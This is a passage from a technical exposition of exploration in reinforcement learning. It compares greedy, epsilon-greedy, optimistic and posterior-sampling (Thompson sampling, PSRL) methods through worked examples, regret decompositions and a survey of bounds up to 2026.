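Making the greedy algorithm try each arm several times at the start helps less than one might expect. The most obvious failure, in which the better arm gives no reward in any of its initial tries, becomes exponentially less likely as the number of tries grows. But an exercise in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) is to prove that the overall chance of failure is much larger, at least proportional to the difference between the arms' mean rewards. The proof applies when the initial tries are too few to tell the arms apart, because it relies on the better arm having a fair chance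 of looking worse after them.

A larger test by Russo and colleagues concerns recommendations. An agent shows each user an ordered list of items, and the user clicks on the first attractive one, if any. The agent earns 1 for a click. Each item has a fixed probability of being attractive, which the researchers drew from a Beta(1, 40) distribution with a mean of about 0.024. The agents used the same distribution as their prior, so their initial beliefs were correct. The test covered 1,000 randomly generated problems of each size, with 20,000 users in each.

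The third method in the comparison was a form of optimism. It adds a bonus to each item's estimate, and the bonus is larger for items with less data. The researchers tried many bonus sizes, and the table gives the result for the best one.

| Problem | Thompson sampling | Greedy | Optimism, best bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 items, 100 shown | 71.5 | 135.4 | 115.3 |
| 50 items, 10 shown | 183.4 | 333.7 | 159.6 |

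The numbers are total regret, in lost clicks. The greedy algorithm lost nearly twice as many clicks as Thompson sampling in both problems. The optimistic algorithm beat Thompson sampling in the smaller problem, but only after the researchers had tuned its bonus on that same problem. With the standard bonus, the optimistic algorithm did far worse than the greedy one, losing 1,222.8 clicks in the larger problem and 711.1 in the smaller.

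The prior made the greedy algorithm explore a little, so it did not fail completely. When a user looks at an item and ignores it, the item's estimate drops just below that of an untried item, so the algorithm replaces it and gradually works through the catalogue. But it stops exploring too early. Every item off the list has an estimate of at most 0.024, so an item whose true probability is 0.04 can stay on the list forever if its estimate remains above that, even though the best 100 of 1,000 items typically have probabilities above about 0.056.

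### Adding random actions

Robbins observed in 1952 that, to maximise long-run average reward, an agent must keep trying every arm indefinitely, or it may miss the best one. Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi (2025), in *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling*, contrast this with a 1974 result by Rothschild. He showed that an agent that plans optimally and values future rewards less than present ones eventually settles on a single arm, which with positive probability is the wrong one. Stopping exploration is therefore not always an error. The mean planner's mistake is to stop without considering how much future it has in which to use what it might learn.

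The simplest way to follow Robbins's principle is to add random actions. An ε-greedy agent takes a uniformly random action with a small probability ε and otherwise acts like the mean planner. With ε = 0.1 in the door example, it opens the door in 5% of episodes, so it takes 20 episodes on average to learn what is behind it, compared with 3.3 for posterior sampling. It also keeps acting at random after it has learned the answer, which adds an expected regret per episode of 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02 if the door leads to 1 and 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03 if it leads to 0, or 0.027 on average. This is much less than the mean planner's 0.12, but total regret still grows without limit.

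Random actions are also a poor way to choose what to learn about. Russo and colleagues give the example of an agent that has tried arms 1 and 2 a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and arm 3 three times, with one success. The agent estimates their success rates at about 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4.

- The greedy algorithm chooses arm 1. If nothing else changed, that arm would have to fail 501 times in a row before its estimate dropped below that of arm 3.
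- An ε-greedy agent spends as many random tries on arm 2, which is almost certainly worse than arm 1, as on arm 3, which may well be better.
- Thompson sampling chooses arm 1 with probability 0.82, arm 3 with probability 0.18 and arm 2 almost never. The 0.18 is the posterior probability that arm 3 pays more than 0.6 on average. With a uniform prior, one success and two failures give a Beta(2, 3) posterior, which has 0.179 of its probability above 0.6.

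The waste is greater in problems with more options. In the tutorial's test, a commuter must learn the fastest of 184,756 routes through a road network. ε-greedy learned far more slowly than Thompson sampling because a random route is seldom informative.

The difference is even greater when an experiment takes several steps. Suppose the door is at the end of a corridor with five steps, and at each step the agent can leave and take the safe reward of 0.6. The mean planner leaves at the first step, and would leave at every later one. An ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 reaches the end only if it makes the right random choice five times in a row, which has a probability of 0.05⁵, or about one in 3.2 million episodes. Posterior sampling still has a 30% chance of reaching the door in the first episode.

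One improvement is to reduce ε over time, so that the agent explores a lot at first and less later. Slivkins notes that even in a bandit with two arms, the best worst-case regret that a schedule fixed in advance can achieve after T rounds grows roughly as T^(2/3), while methods that adapt their exploration to what they observe achieve roughly √T. After a million rounds, this is about 10,000 compared with 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Thompson sampling is one of the adaptive methods.

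With a shrinking ε, the agent may also never correct a false belief. Scott Garrabrant gives an example in *Geometric Exploration, Arithmetic Exploitation*. One of the agent's hypotheses is correct except that it predicts wolves will eat the agent if it takes action a. If the agent gives this hypothesis enough weight, it never takes a and never discovers that there are no wolves. Even a small weight can be enough. If a is really worth 1, the next best action is worth 0.9, and being eaten is worth −100, the mean planner avoids a once the probability of wolves reaches about 0.1%.

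With a constant ε, the agent eventually takes a by chance and learns the truth. Now suppose the hypothesis predicts wolves only on days whose number is a power of two, and the agent explores on day t with probability 1/t. On other days the hypothesis agrees with the truth, so nothing the agent sees on those days counts against it. The chance that the agent never explores on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on is

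(1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/8)… ≈ 0.29.

In that case the agent avoids a on every such day forever, and these may be the days that matter most. The agent explores infinitely often in total, but the expected number of times it explores on those days is finite. If ε decays more slowly, the failure becomes less likely but remains possible. With ε = t^(−1/3), the chance that the agent never explores on any of those days is still about 0.4%, and a hypothesis that predicts wolves on rarer days would raise that chance.

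Garrabrant also considers a rule that chooses the action most likely to be best. This rule ignores the size of the predicted losses, so a hypothesis with a probability of 0.1% cannot control the choice. But in the door example, taking the safe reward has a 70% chance of being the better choice, so an agent following this rule never opens the door either.

Posterior sampling explores on exactly the days when the hypotheses disagree about what to do. On an ordinary day, every hypothesis recommends a, so the agent takes it. On a day that is a power of two, the agent avoids a only if it draws the wolves hypothesis. If it gives that hypothesis a probability of 0.1%, it takes a on the first such day with probability 0.999, and if it survives, it knows the wolves hypothesis is false. Garrabrant argues that, as long as the true hypothesis has some prior probability, the chance that a sampling agent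 takes the right action approaches 1 while the share of days it spends exploring approaches zero. The argument assumes that the agent can carry on after a mistake, which it could not do if the wolves were real.

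## How posterior sampling works and why its errors cancel on average

Posterior sampling eventually opens the door because it keeps some chance of trying any action that could still be the best. This also keeps its regret low, on average over the prior, in every finite episodic MDP. The proof rests on a simple fact about random draws, which a small example helps explain.

### A cliff with unknown odds

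An agent starts each episode at the foot of a cliff. It can stay, which earns 0.6 and ends the episode, or it can climb. A climb takes it to the summit, to a ledge halfway up, or back to the ground. Reaching the summit earns 1, returning to the ground earns 0, and both end the episode. If the agent reaches the ledge, it climbs again and ends up at the summit or on the ground.

The agent doesn't know the probabilities of these outcomes, so it gives each one a pseudo-count of 1. Its belief about the first climb is a Dirichlet distribution with parameters 1, 1 and 1, for summit, ledge and ground. Its belief about the climb from the ledge has parameters 1 and 1, for summit and ground. In reality, the first climb reaches the summit with probability 0.3 and the ledge with probability 0.6, and a climb from the ledge reaches the summit with probability 0.9. Climbing is therefore worth 0.3 + 0.6 ×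 0.9 = 0.84, and the agent should always climb.

PSRL might begin like this:

- Episode 1: The agent draws probabilities of 0.21, 0.34 and 0.45 for the first climb and a success probability of 0.62 for the second. It solves this model backwards from the last step. The ledge is worth 0.62, so climbing is worth 0.21 + 0.34 × 0.62, or about 0.42. This is less than 0.6, so the agent stays. It has observed no climb, and its parameters do not change.
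- Episode 2: The agent draws 0.48, 0.37 and 0.15 for the first climb and 0.55 for the second. Climbing is now worth 0.48 + 0.37 × 0.55, or about 0.68, so the agent climbs. It reaches the ledge and then the summit. The parameters for the first climb become 1, 2 and 1, and those for the second become 2 and 1.
- Episode 3: The agent draws again, this time from the updated distributions.

Under the initial beliefs, climbing is worth more than 0.6 in about 36% of draws. Because the agent draws from its own beliefs, this is also the probability it assigns to climbing being the better plan. After the successful climb in episode 2, both numbers rise to about 49%.

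PSRL follows each policy with the posterior probability that the policy is optimal. Russo and colleagues point out that one can treat an episode as a single round of a bandit problem in which every policy is an arm. PSRL is then ordinary Thompson sampling over policies. The agent doesn't need to list the policies, because sampling one model from the posterior and planning in it picks a policy with the right probability. Listing them would be infeasible even in small problems. With 20 states, 4 actions and 20 steps per episode, there are 4⁴⁰⁰ policies.

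The mean planner estimates the value of climbing as 1/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 0.5, so it stays in every episode. Even if its data included the successful climb from episode 2, its estimate would rise only to 1/4 + 1/2 × 2/3, or about 0.58.

### The draw and the truth have the same distribution

Write M* for the true MDP and M_k for the MDP that PSRL draws in episode k. Given the data so far, the agent's belief about M* is the posterior, and the agent draws M_k from that same posterior. So for any quantity g that depends only on the model and the past data,

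E[ g(M*) | data ] = E[ g(M_k) | data ].

Osband and colleagues built their 2013 proof on this identity. The two models are still independent given the data, so a particular draw can be badly wrong. In episode 1, for example, climbing was worth 0.42 in the sampled model and 0.84 in the true one.

The useful choice of g is a model's optimal value, which is the expected reward of its best policy. Under the agent's initial beliefs, the expected optimal value of the true cliff is about 0.656, and so is the average optimal value of the models PSRL draws.

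Now write V(M, π) for the expected reward of policy π in model M. The regret in episode k is V(M*, π*) − V(M*, π_k), where π* is the best policy for the true model and π_k is the best policy for the drawn one. Adding and subtracting V(M_k, π_k) gives

regret = [ V(M*, π*) − V(M_k, π_k) ] + [ V(M_k, π_k) − V(M*, π_k) ].

The first bracket is the value gap, the difference between the optimal values of the true and the drawn model. The second is the prediction error, the difference between the policy's predicted value under the drawn model and its actual value under the true model. By the identity, the value gap is zero on average, so the expected regret of PSRL equals its expected prediction error.

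The errors cancel only on average, and single episodes can look quite different. The table shows the two episodes above, followed by a case in which the agent makes the same draw as in episode 2 but climbing is really worth only 0.3.

| Case | True optimal value | Drawn optimal value | Policy really earns | Value gap | Prediction error | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode 1, agent stays | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
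| Episode 2, agent climbs | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.16 | −0.16 | 0 |
| Bad cliff, agent climbs | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.30 | −0.08 | 0.38 | 0.30 |

The draws tend to be too low on the good cliff and too high on bad cliffs. The agent's prior contains both kinds in the right proportions, so these errors cancel on average.

The expected regret of the first episode is 0.093, whether calculated from rewards or from prediction errors. PSRL earns 0.6 when it stays and 0.5 on average when it climbs, for an overall average of 0.564, which is 0.093 below the expected optimal value of 0.656. The agent makes no prediction error when it stays. When it climbs, the climb's value averages 0.755 under the drawn model, but its true value averages 0.5. Multiplying the difference of 0.255 by the 36% chance of climbing also gives 0.093.

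### Errors along the path

The identity replaces a question about the unknown best policy with one about the policy the agent follows, so the agent's own data can reduce its regret.

Suppose that the agent is in some state and follows π_k. The drawn model and the true one may disagree about where the next step leads. Take the drawn model's values for the possible next states and average them twice, once with the drawn transition probabilities and once with the true ones. The difference is the one-step error in that state, plus any error in the reward. What remains of the prediction error is the same kind of difference one step later, averaged over where the agent really goes. Repeating this to the end of the episode gives

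prediction error = expected sum of the one-step errors in the states that the agent really visits.

In episode 2, the ledge was worth 0.55 and the first climb 0.6835 under the drawn model. With the true probabilities and the same value for the ledge, the first climb was worth 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.63, so its one-step error was 0.0535. At the ledge, the error was 0.55 − 0.9 = −0.35. The agent reaches the ledge with probability 0.6, so this error contributes −0.21. The sum is −0.1565, the prediction error in the table before rounding.

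Errors about states the agent does not reach have no effect on the sum. In the states it does reach, the agent observes the transitions that the drawn model may have gotten wrong, so later draws will be closer to the truth there. A policy that performs worse than its drawn model predicts therefore produces the data that will correct the model. A policy that performs as predicted adds no regret on average.

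### Why the same argument fails for the mean planner

The split is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any planner that solves a model. For the mean planner, M_k becomes the posterior-mean model M̄, and the two brackets swap roles.

Suppose that the conditions for the mean model to give correct values hold: independent unknowns and no state visited twice in an episode. The cliff satisfies both. The mean planner's prediction error is then zero on average, and all of its regret is in the value gap. Its planned value is the highest average reward that any single policy achieves over the hypotheses. The expected optimal value lets the policy differ from one hypothesis to another, so it is at least as high:

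max over π of E[ V(M*, π) ] ≤ E[ max over π of V(M*, π) ].

On the cliff, the two sides are 0.6 and 0.656, and the mean planner loses the difference, 0.056, in every episode. In the door example, it loses 0.72 − 0.60 = 0.12.

This gap need not shrink, because the agent learns nothing about the climb by staying. In the first episode on the cliff, PSRL's regret of 0.093 is higher than the mean planner's 0.056, but PSRL's regret comes from climbing, which is also how the agent learns the odds.

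When the conditions fail, the value gap can be negative or positive. It is 0.9 − 0.969 = −0.069 for the gate that may never open, and 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 for the corridor with swapped controls and a safe option worth 0.3.

### Optimism on average

Before 2013, nearly all algorithms with regret guarantees used optimism to control the value gap. An optimistic planner builds a set of all the MDPs that are still statistically plausible, finds the combination of model and policy with the highest value, and follows that policy. As long as the true MDP is in the set, the planned value is at least the true optimal value, so the value gap is never positive. Only the prediction error is left to bound, and data from the path reduces it.

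| Method | Value gap | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic planning | Zero or negative, with high probability | Shrinks with data from the path |
| PSRL | Zero on average | Shrinks with data from the path |
| Mean planner, when the mean model's values are correct | Zero or positive, need not shrink | Zero on average |

Osband and Van Roy (2017), in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, describe PSRL as a "stochastically optimistic" algorithm. They call a random quantity X stochastically optimistic for another quantity Y if

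E[ u(X) ] ≥ E[ u(Y) ] for every function u that is increasing and convex.

An increasing function is larger at higher values, and a convex one has a larger average when values are more spread out around the same mean. X can therefore be optimistic by being higher on average, more variable, or both. The optimal value of PSRL's draw has the same distribution as the true optimal value, so the condition holds with equality. For the cliff, let u(x) be the amount by which x exceeds 0.6, or zero if it doesn't. The average of u is 0.056 for both the true optimal value and that of PSRL's draw, but zero for the mean planner, because its value is fixed at 0.6 and doesn't reflect the possibility that climbing is good.

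Because the value gap cancels, Osband and Van Roy could carry guarantees over from optimistic methods to PSRL. If an optimistic algorithm's regret bound f is proved in the standard way, using a confidence set that contains the true model, the split above and a count of visits, then PSRL's Bayesian regret is at most 2f + 2. Russo and Van Roy (2013) had earlier proved a similar result for bandits in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling*. PSRL never calculates a confidence set, which is needed only in the proof, so its bound is as good as the best confidence set anyone can devise would give, even if no one has thought of that set yet.

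Optimistic algorithms have to calculate confidence sets, and the sets they can handle are often far too large. Suppose a step leads to one of 100 states with equal probability, and the agent's estimate of the reward in each state has a standard error of 0.1. If the errors are independent, many of them cancel, and the average reward has a standard error of only 0.01. An optimistic planner that treats each state separately raises all 100 estimates at once, so its average is too high by about 0.1. A posterior draw is too high in some states and too low in others, so its average is off by only about 0.01. The optimistic planner's error is larger by a factor of ten, the square root of the number of states. A planner could avoid this by considering only combinations of errors that are jointly plausible, but doing so can be computationally intractable. Other researchers have proved that it can be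 NP-hard for bandits with linear rewards.

In simulations by Osband and colleagues, PSRL had much lower regret than UCRL2, a well-known optimistic algorithm. One test problem, RiverSwim, has six states in a row, with a small reward at the left end and a much larger one at the right end. Swimming left always works, but swimming right is against the current and often fails. Over 10,000 steps in episodes of 20, PSRL's total regret was about 69 and UCRL2's was about 1,260. On random MDPs with ten states and five actions, drawn from PSRL's own prior, the figures were 10,400 and 59,200.

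### How fast the regret grows

The bounds on PSRL's regret depend on the number of states S, actions A, steps per episode H and episodes K. Rewards are between 0 and 1 at each step, and the bounds omit constants and logarithmic factors.

The total error can be estimated by counting visits to each state-action pair. After n visits to a pair, the typical one-step error is about 1/√n times the range of possible next-state values, which is at most H, the most reward an episode can give. Summing 1/√n over N visits gives about 2√N. The agent makes HK visits in total, and the sum is largest if it spreads them evenly over the SA pairs, which gives 2√(SAHK). Multiplying by the range H gives a total error of order H√(SAHK), or √(SAH³K).

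In 2013, Osband and colleagues obtained a bound larger than this by a factor of √S, because they controlled the total error in the vector of S next-state probabilities. That error is about √(S/n). Their bound holds for any prior.

The 2017 paper removed the extra factor for independent Dirichlet priors. A one-step error depends only on the average value of the next state, where errors in the individual probabilities largely cancel. To prove this, Osband and Van Roy used stochastic optimism again. They compared the average value under a Dirichlet draw with a normal distribution that has the same mean and a variance of 1 divided by the sum of the Dirichlet parameters. The normal distribution is stochastically optimistic for the Dirichlet average, and its spread does not depend on the number of states.

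They also conjectured that the true rate was lower by a further factor of √H. The calculation above assumes that every step can have the largest possible error, but an agent can lose at most H reward in an episode. Once it reaches a state worth nothing, it cannot lose any more in that episode. The variances of the value from one step to the next therefore add up to about H² over an episode rather than H³, so the errors accumulate more slowly.

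An experiment on a chain with N states and episodes of N steps supported the conjecture. The agent earned reward only by going right at every step. The researchers ran ten random seeds for chain lengths from 2 to 100, with up to ten million episodes each, and measured how long each algorithm took to bring its average regret per episode down to 0.1. The 2013 rate implies that this time grows like N⁵, the rate from the 2017 theorem implies N⁴, and the conjecture implies N³. UCRL2 followed the N⁵ prediction and PSRL the N³ prediction. A third algorithm, which replaced the posterior draws with the normal distributions from the proof, followed N⁴. PSRL scaled better than this third algorithm, which suggests that the proof was loose.

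Goo and Hong (September 2026) proved the conjectured rate for any prior, not just independent Dirichlet ones, in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*. Their main theorem covers MDPs whose transition probabilities may differ from step to step, where the rate is √(SAH³K). If the probabilities are the same at every step, the agent can pool its data across steps and the rate is √(SAH²K). Both rates are minimax, so no algorithm can guarantee a lower rate for every prior, though an easy prior may allow much lower regret.

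The table shows each leading term for 20 states, 4 actions and a million episodes of 20 steps, over which an agent can lose at most 20 million units of reward.

| Result | Prior | Transition probabilities | Rate | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osband and colleagues, 2013 | Any | Same at every step | S√(AH³K) | 3.6 million |
| Osband and Van Roy, 2017 | Independent Dirichlet | Same at every step | √(SAH³K) | 0.8 million |
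| Goo and Hong, 2026 | Any | Same at every step | √(SAH²K) | 0.18 million |
| Goo and Hong, 2026 | Any | May differ by step | √(SAH³K) | 0.8 million |

Goo and Hong's main bound also has a lower-order term of S²AH², which does not grow with the number of episodes except through logarithms. In the example, this term is 640,000, and it exceeds the leading term until the agent has completed about S³AH episodes, which is also 640,000. The theorem therefore establishes PSRL's long-run rate but implies little about its early episodes.

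### The obstacle in the proof

The one-step error is the difference between the drawn and true transition probabilities, weighted by the drawn model's values for the next states. If those values were fixed in advance, errors in the probabilities would mostly cancel on average. The difficulty was that the values come from the same draw as the probabilities, so the two can be wrong together.

Suppose the agent on the cliff thinks that one hidden fact, the quality of the rock, determines both how often a climb reaches the ledge and how good the ledge is as a starting point. A draw that overstates the rock's quality then overstates both. With many possible next states, the values could line up with all the errors in the probabilities, and ruling this out for every possible set of values introduces the factor of √S. Independent Dirichlet priors limit this alignment, but arbitrary priors need not.

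Goo and Hong deal with this by introducing the observed frequencies of next states as a reference point. They split the one-step error into three parts:

- The drawn probabilities minus the observed frequencies, weighted by the drawn model's values.
- The observed frequencies minus the true probabilities, weighted by the true model's values.
- The observed frequencies minus the true probabilities, weighted by the difference between the two models' values.

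The part with the true model's values is easy to bound because those values are fixed, so the observed average converges on the true average at the usual rate of 1/√n, with no factor for the number of states. This gives a test for any candidate model, which passes if its own prediction of the average next value is close to the observed average. The true model almost always passes. Given the data, the drawn model has the same distribution as the true one, so it passes just as often. This bounds the part with the drawn model's values without any assumption about the prior.

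The part with the difference in values still has a factor of √S. But it depends on how much that difference varies across possible next states, and Goo and Hong show that this variation is small whenever the one-step errors and the regret are small. This part therefore shrinks with the regret as the agent learns, and it ends up in the lower-order term.

They also explain why another line of proof had not settled the question. It bounds the regret by the square root of K × Γ × E, where Γ measures the squared regret the agent incurs per unit of information and E measures how much there is to learn. Suppose there are A intermediate states, each with one good action. If the same one of A actions is good in every state, E is small, but Γ is large because each failure rules out only one action. If every state has its own good action, one of two, E is large, but Γ is small because a single visit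 to a state reveals its good action. The product of Γ and E is about A in both cases. A proof that takes the worst Γ and the worst E separately combines the large Γ of the first problem with the large E of the second and gets about A²/log A.

The 2017 transfer theorem had not been enough either. UCBVI, the best-known optimistic algorithm with a minimax guarantee, adds bonuses to its value estimates. The resulting values need not be the optimal values of any single MDP, so its proof does not have the form the theorem requires.

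Goo and Hong assume that the agent draws exactly from the posterior and solves the drawn model exactly. Their method also extends beyond small tables of states. If the transition probabilities are weighted sums of known functions with d unknown weights at each step, PSRL's regret is of order d√(H³K). This is again the minimax rate, and it doesn't depend on the number of states.

### One unlucky environment

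All of these bounds are averages over the prior, so they can be small even when the loss in one environment is large. Suppose the agent in the door example assigns a probability of only 0.001 to the hypothesis that the door leads to a reward of 1. Until it has opened the door, PSRL opens it with probability 0.001 in each episode. If the door does lead to 1, the agent takes the safe reward of 0.6 for 999 episodes on average before opening it, and loses about 400 in total. This loss has a weight of 0.001 in the Bayesian regret, so it contributes only 0.4. The total Bayesian regret stays below 1 however many episodes there are.

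If a family of environments has prior probability ε, the expected regret within that family is at most the Bayesian regret divided by ε. Osband and colleagues use this to show that PSRL's average regret per step goes to zero in any family with positive prior probability. But the bound is weak when ε is small, and there is none if the prior rules out the true environment. With a continuous prior such as the Dirichlet distribution, every individual MDP has probability zero, so the argument works only for regions around the true MDP.

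The cancellation also needs the right prior. If the agent's prior differs from the distribution that generates the environments, the true model and the draw no longer have the same distribution. The damage can be modest. In the recommendation test with 1,000 items, Russo and colleagues also tried a uniform prior, which greatly overrates the average item. Thompson sampling lost 82.5 clicks, about 15% more than with the correct prior. The greedy algorithm lost 101.6, a quarter fewer than with the correct prior, perhaps because overrating items acts as a kind of optimism. The chains in the 2017 experiment were also very different from typical draws from PSRL's uniform prior, yet PSRL learned the optimal policy in every run.

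A guarantee for every environment is harder to prove because the true model is then fixed rather than drawn from the posterior. The value gap can be positive episode after episode, as it was in both episodes on the good cliff. *Q-learning with Posterior Sampling* (2025) points out that a posterior draw is optimistic only with some constant probability, not with probability close to 1. Agrawal and Goyal proved that this is enough for a guarantee in bandits. In an MDP, the draw may have to be favourable at several steps at once, and the probabilities multiply.

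### Variants that add optimism

The usual remedy is to draw more than once. In *Optimistic Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, Agrawal and Jia (2022) draw several transition vectors for each state and action from a widened version of the posterior, and let the planner use whichever is most favourable. They proved a high-probability bound for learning without episodes or resets in any MDP where the agent can get from any state to any other. The number of draws grows in proportion to the number of states. They say it isn't clear whether the algorithm needs the extra draws or only the proof does.

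Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Few Samples and Tight Guarantees*, reduced the number of draws to one that grows only logarithmically. Their algorithm, OPSRL, changes PSRL in three ways:

- It divides all the Dirichlet parameters by a constant. The average stays the same, but the draws spread out more.
- It adds an imaginary state that pays more than any real one, and gives every state-action pair some pseudo-counts for moving there. Actions that the agent has seldom tried therefore look attractive.
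- It makes several draws for each state, action and step, and plans with the one that gives the highest value.

Each draw is optimistic with a probability of at least about 8%, so the chance that none is optimistic falls exponentially with the number of draws. For S = 20 states, A = 4 actions, H = 20 steps per episode and K = 10,000 episodes, the theorem requires 237 draws for OPSRL's regret bound to hold with 90% probability. After an initial period, that bound is of order √(SAH³K) in any fixed environment. PSRL's Bayesian regret bound has the same rate, but it is an average over environments drawn from the prior, so it doesn't guarantee that rate in each one.

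This stronger guarantee did not visibly improve performance in the paper's experiment, a grid world with 100 states and episodes of 50 steps. Averaged over four runs, OPSRL performed about as well as plain PSRL, and both did better than algorithms that add exploration bonuses. The extra optimism seems to protect against rare failures, which are unlikely to appear in so few runs of one ordinary problem.

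*OPSRL-SSP* (Xu, Wei and Chen, November 2026) extended the approach to stochastic shortest path problems. In these problems, the agent incurs a cost at each step until it reaches a goal, so an episode has no fixed length and a bad policy may never finish. The earlier PSRL bound for these problems was too large by a factor of √S. OPSRL-SSP achieves the minimax rate of B√(SAK) with high probability, plus a lower-order term of BS²A, where B is an upper limit on the expected cost of the best policy. Since the total number of steps is unknown in advance, the algorithm slowly increases its number of draws over time. The imaginary state has a negative cost, which makes it attractive to an agent that minimises cost. In tests on random MDPs and grid worlds, the algorithm was again competitive with plain sampling but not clearly better.

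Tiapkin and colleagues left open whether PSRL with a single, unmodified draw has a high-probability bound in every environment. Goo and Hong's theorem does not answer this because it bounds Bayesian regret. The worst-case question is also open for continuous states and actions. Flynn, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control*, suggest drawing from a posterior tilted towards models with high values, known as "feel-good" sampling. The tilted distribution is no longer a Gaussian process, which makes its errors harder to bound.

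## How long to follow one sampled model

Much of PSRL's advantage comes from following one sampled model for a whole episode. An agent that resamples too often can learn far more slowly. In an environment that never resets, the agent has to decide when to resample.

### Redrawing inside a simulation

A planner can estimate the value of a sequence of actions by simulating it. It uses a hypothesis to generate the next state, then the one after that, and adds up the rewards. Suppose the planner draws a fresh hypothesis from the posterior before every simulated step, M₁ for the first step, M₂ for the second and so on. The draws are independent, so the probability of simulating the states s₁, s₂, … is

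E[ P_M₁(s₁|s₀,a₀) × P_M₂(s₂|s₁,a₁) × … ] = E[ P_M₁(s₁|s₀,a₀) ] × E[ P_M₂(s₂|s₁,a₁) ] × …

= P̄(s₁|s₀,a₀) × P̄(s₂|s₁,a₁) × …

If the planner independently draws a new hypothesis from the same posterior at every simulated step, it is simulating the posterior-mean model. The average probability of a sequence of transitions is then the product of their average probabilities. If the planner keeps one hypothesis for the whole simulation, every transition probability depends on the same draw, and this equality fails. In the two-button chain, the probability that four presses of button 1 all move the agent right is 0.214 with a new draw at each step and 0.328 with a single draw.

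A simulation can draw a new model at every step without this error if it updates the posterior on the simulated outcomes before each draw. By the chain rule of probability, each sequence of states is then as likely as it would be if the simulation kept one sampled model throughout.

### Redrawing while acting

An agent can also draw a new hypothesis before every real action. It solves that hypothesis, takes the first action of the resulting policy, and repeats the process from the next state. This differs from planning on the mean model because each plan is based on a single hypothesis. But the agent carries out only the first action of each plan, and the next plan may send it in the opposite direction.

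Russo and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chain of states numbered from −N to N. The agent starts in the middle and knows how its moves work. It also knows that exactly one end has a reward and that each is equally likely to have it. No other state has a reward, so the agent learns nothing until it reaches an end.

If the agent samples one model per episode, it walks straight to the end where that model places the reward. It either finds the reward there or learns that it is at the other end, so it has learned everything after one episode. If the agent samples a new model at every step, it is equally likely to go left or right each time. In an episode of N steps, it then reaches an end only if all its moves go the same way, which happens with probability 2 × (1/2)^N. This takes 512 episodes on average for N = 10 and 524,288 for N = 20. The probability of reaching the end with the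 reward is (1/2)^N per episode, which matches the tutorial's figure of 2^N episodes before the first reward is expected.

This count assumes that the agent heads for the end it has drawn even when too few steps remain to reach it. If it moved at random in those cases, it would keep its direction with probability 3/4 at each later step and would still need about 240 episodes for N = 20.

The mean planner's model of this chain has correct transitions and an average reward of 0.5 at each end, so the planner walks to one end in the first episode and learns which end is better. Redrawing the model at every real step does far worse here than either PSRL or the mean planner, so it is not a compromise between the two.

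The gap is smaller when the agent starts out knowing less. Russo and colleagues repeated the experiment with a uniform Dirichlet prior over the transitions and a normal prior, with mean 0 and variance 1, over the reward of each state and action. Redrawing at every step was then "not as hopeless", but it still did worse than redrawing once per episode, by a margin that grew with the length of the chain. With these priors, every move teaches the agent something about the transitions and rewards nearby, so even an agent that wanders makes some progress. Redrawing at every step does no harm when a single step reveals everything. In the corridor with swapped controls, for example, the first press shows which button is which, so every later draw has the same controls.

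Deep exploration takes account of what the agent could learn several steps later. An agent that explores deeply will cross a stretch where it learns nothing to reach a place where it can learn something. Sampling once per episode produces deep exploration because the sampled hypothesis gives the agent a reason to make the whole journey. It also takes less computation, since the agent solves one model per episode instead of one per step. *Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process* (Guo, Ho and Singh, 2025) tested a form of posterior sampling on Deep Sea, a benchmark for deep exploration. This form draws the optimal action values directly, without drawing a model first. In the experiments, posterior sampling again explored with little data.

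### Environments that never reset

Many environments have no episodes. A power plant or a network router runs continuously, and an agent that controls it has no natural moment at which to draw again. The usual measure of regret in this setting is

Regret = sum over steps t of [ ρ* − r_t ],

where ρ* is the highest long-run average reward per step that any policy can achieve and r_t is the reward the agent receives at step t.

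Without resets, an agent may never be able to recover from a mistake. Osband and Van Roy's *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* gives the example of an agent that must choose between two states it can never leave. One gives a reward of 1 at every step and the other gives 0, and the agent does not know which is which. Any algorithm then has an expected regret of at least T/2 over T steps. Proofs in this setting therefore assume that the environment is weakly communicating, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other, apart from states that it eventually leaves for good whatever it does.

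Adelman, Keceli and Olivares Nadal (2024), in *Thompson Sampling for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Decision Processes*, propose changing how regret is measured instead. In an example like the one above, the agent learns the truth from its first reward, yet its regret keeps growing. Their "residual regret" compares the agent only with the best it can still do from its present state. They prove that the expected residual regret of Thompson sampling falls to zero exponentially fast if the agent considers a finite number of hypotheses and some further conditions hold.

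The simplest schedule divides time into artificial episodes of equal length. This works well if the problem has a natural period, such as one day of production at a power plant. Otherwise the right length is hard to choose. If the episodes are too short for the optimal policy to earn its reward, the agent may never learn that policy. If they are much too long, the agent keeps following a sampled model that its data already contradict. Each change of policy may also lose some reward, so changing at a fixed rate can add regret at a fixed rate.

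### Why a changing episode length breaks the proof

Optimistic algorithms set the episode length from the data instead of fixing it in advance. UCRL2, for example, starts a new episode whenever the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled. Its regret proof still holds because optimism keeps the value gap at or below zero, however long the episode lasts.

The same rule causes a problem for PSRL. The value gap, here the difference between the optimal average rewards of the true and the drawn model, is zero on average when the model is drawn, but it counts once for every step of the episode. If the episode's length depends on what happens during it, the length also depends on the true model, so gaps in one direction can last longer than gaps in the other.

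Osband and Van Roy show this with an environment that has one state and one action. The reward is either always 1 or always 0, with equal probability. The agent samples a new model as soon as it receives a reward of 1, or after 1,000 steps if it receives none.

- With probability 1/4, the true reward is 1 and the agent draws 0. It redraws after one step, so the value gap is 1 for one step.
- With probability 1/4, the true reward is 0 and the agent draws 1. It keeps this draw for 1,000 steps, so the value gap is −1 for 1,000 steps.
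- Otherwise the draw is correct and there is no gap.

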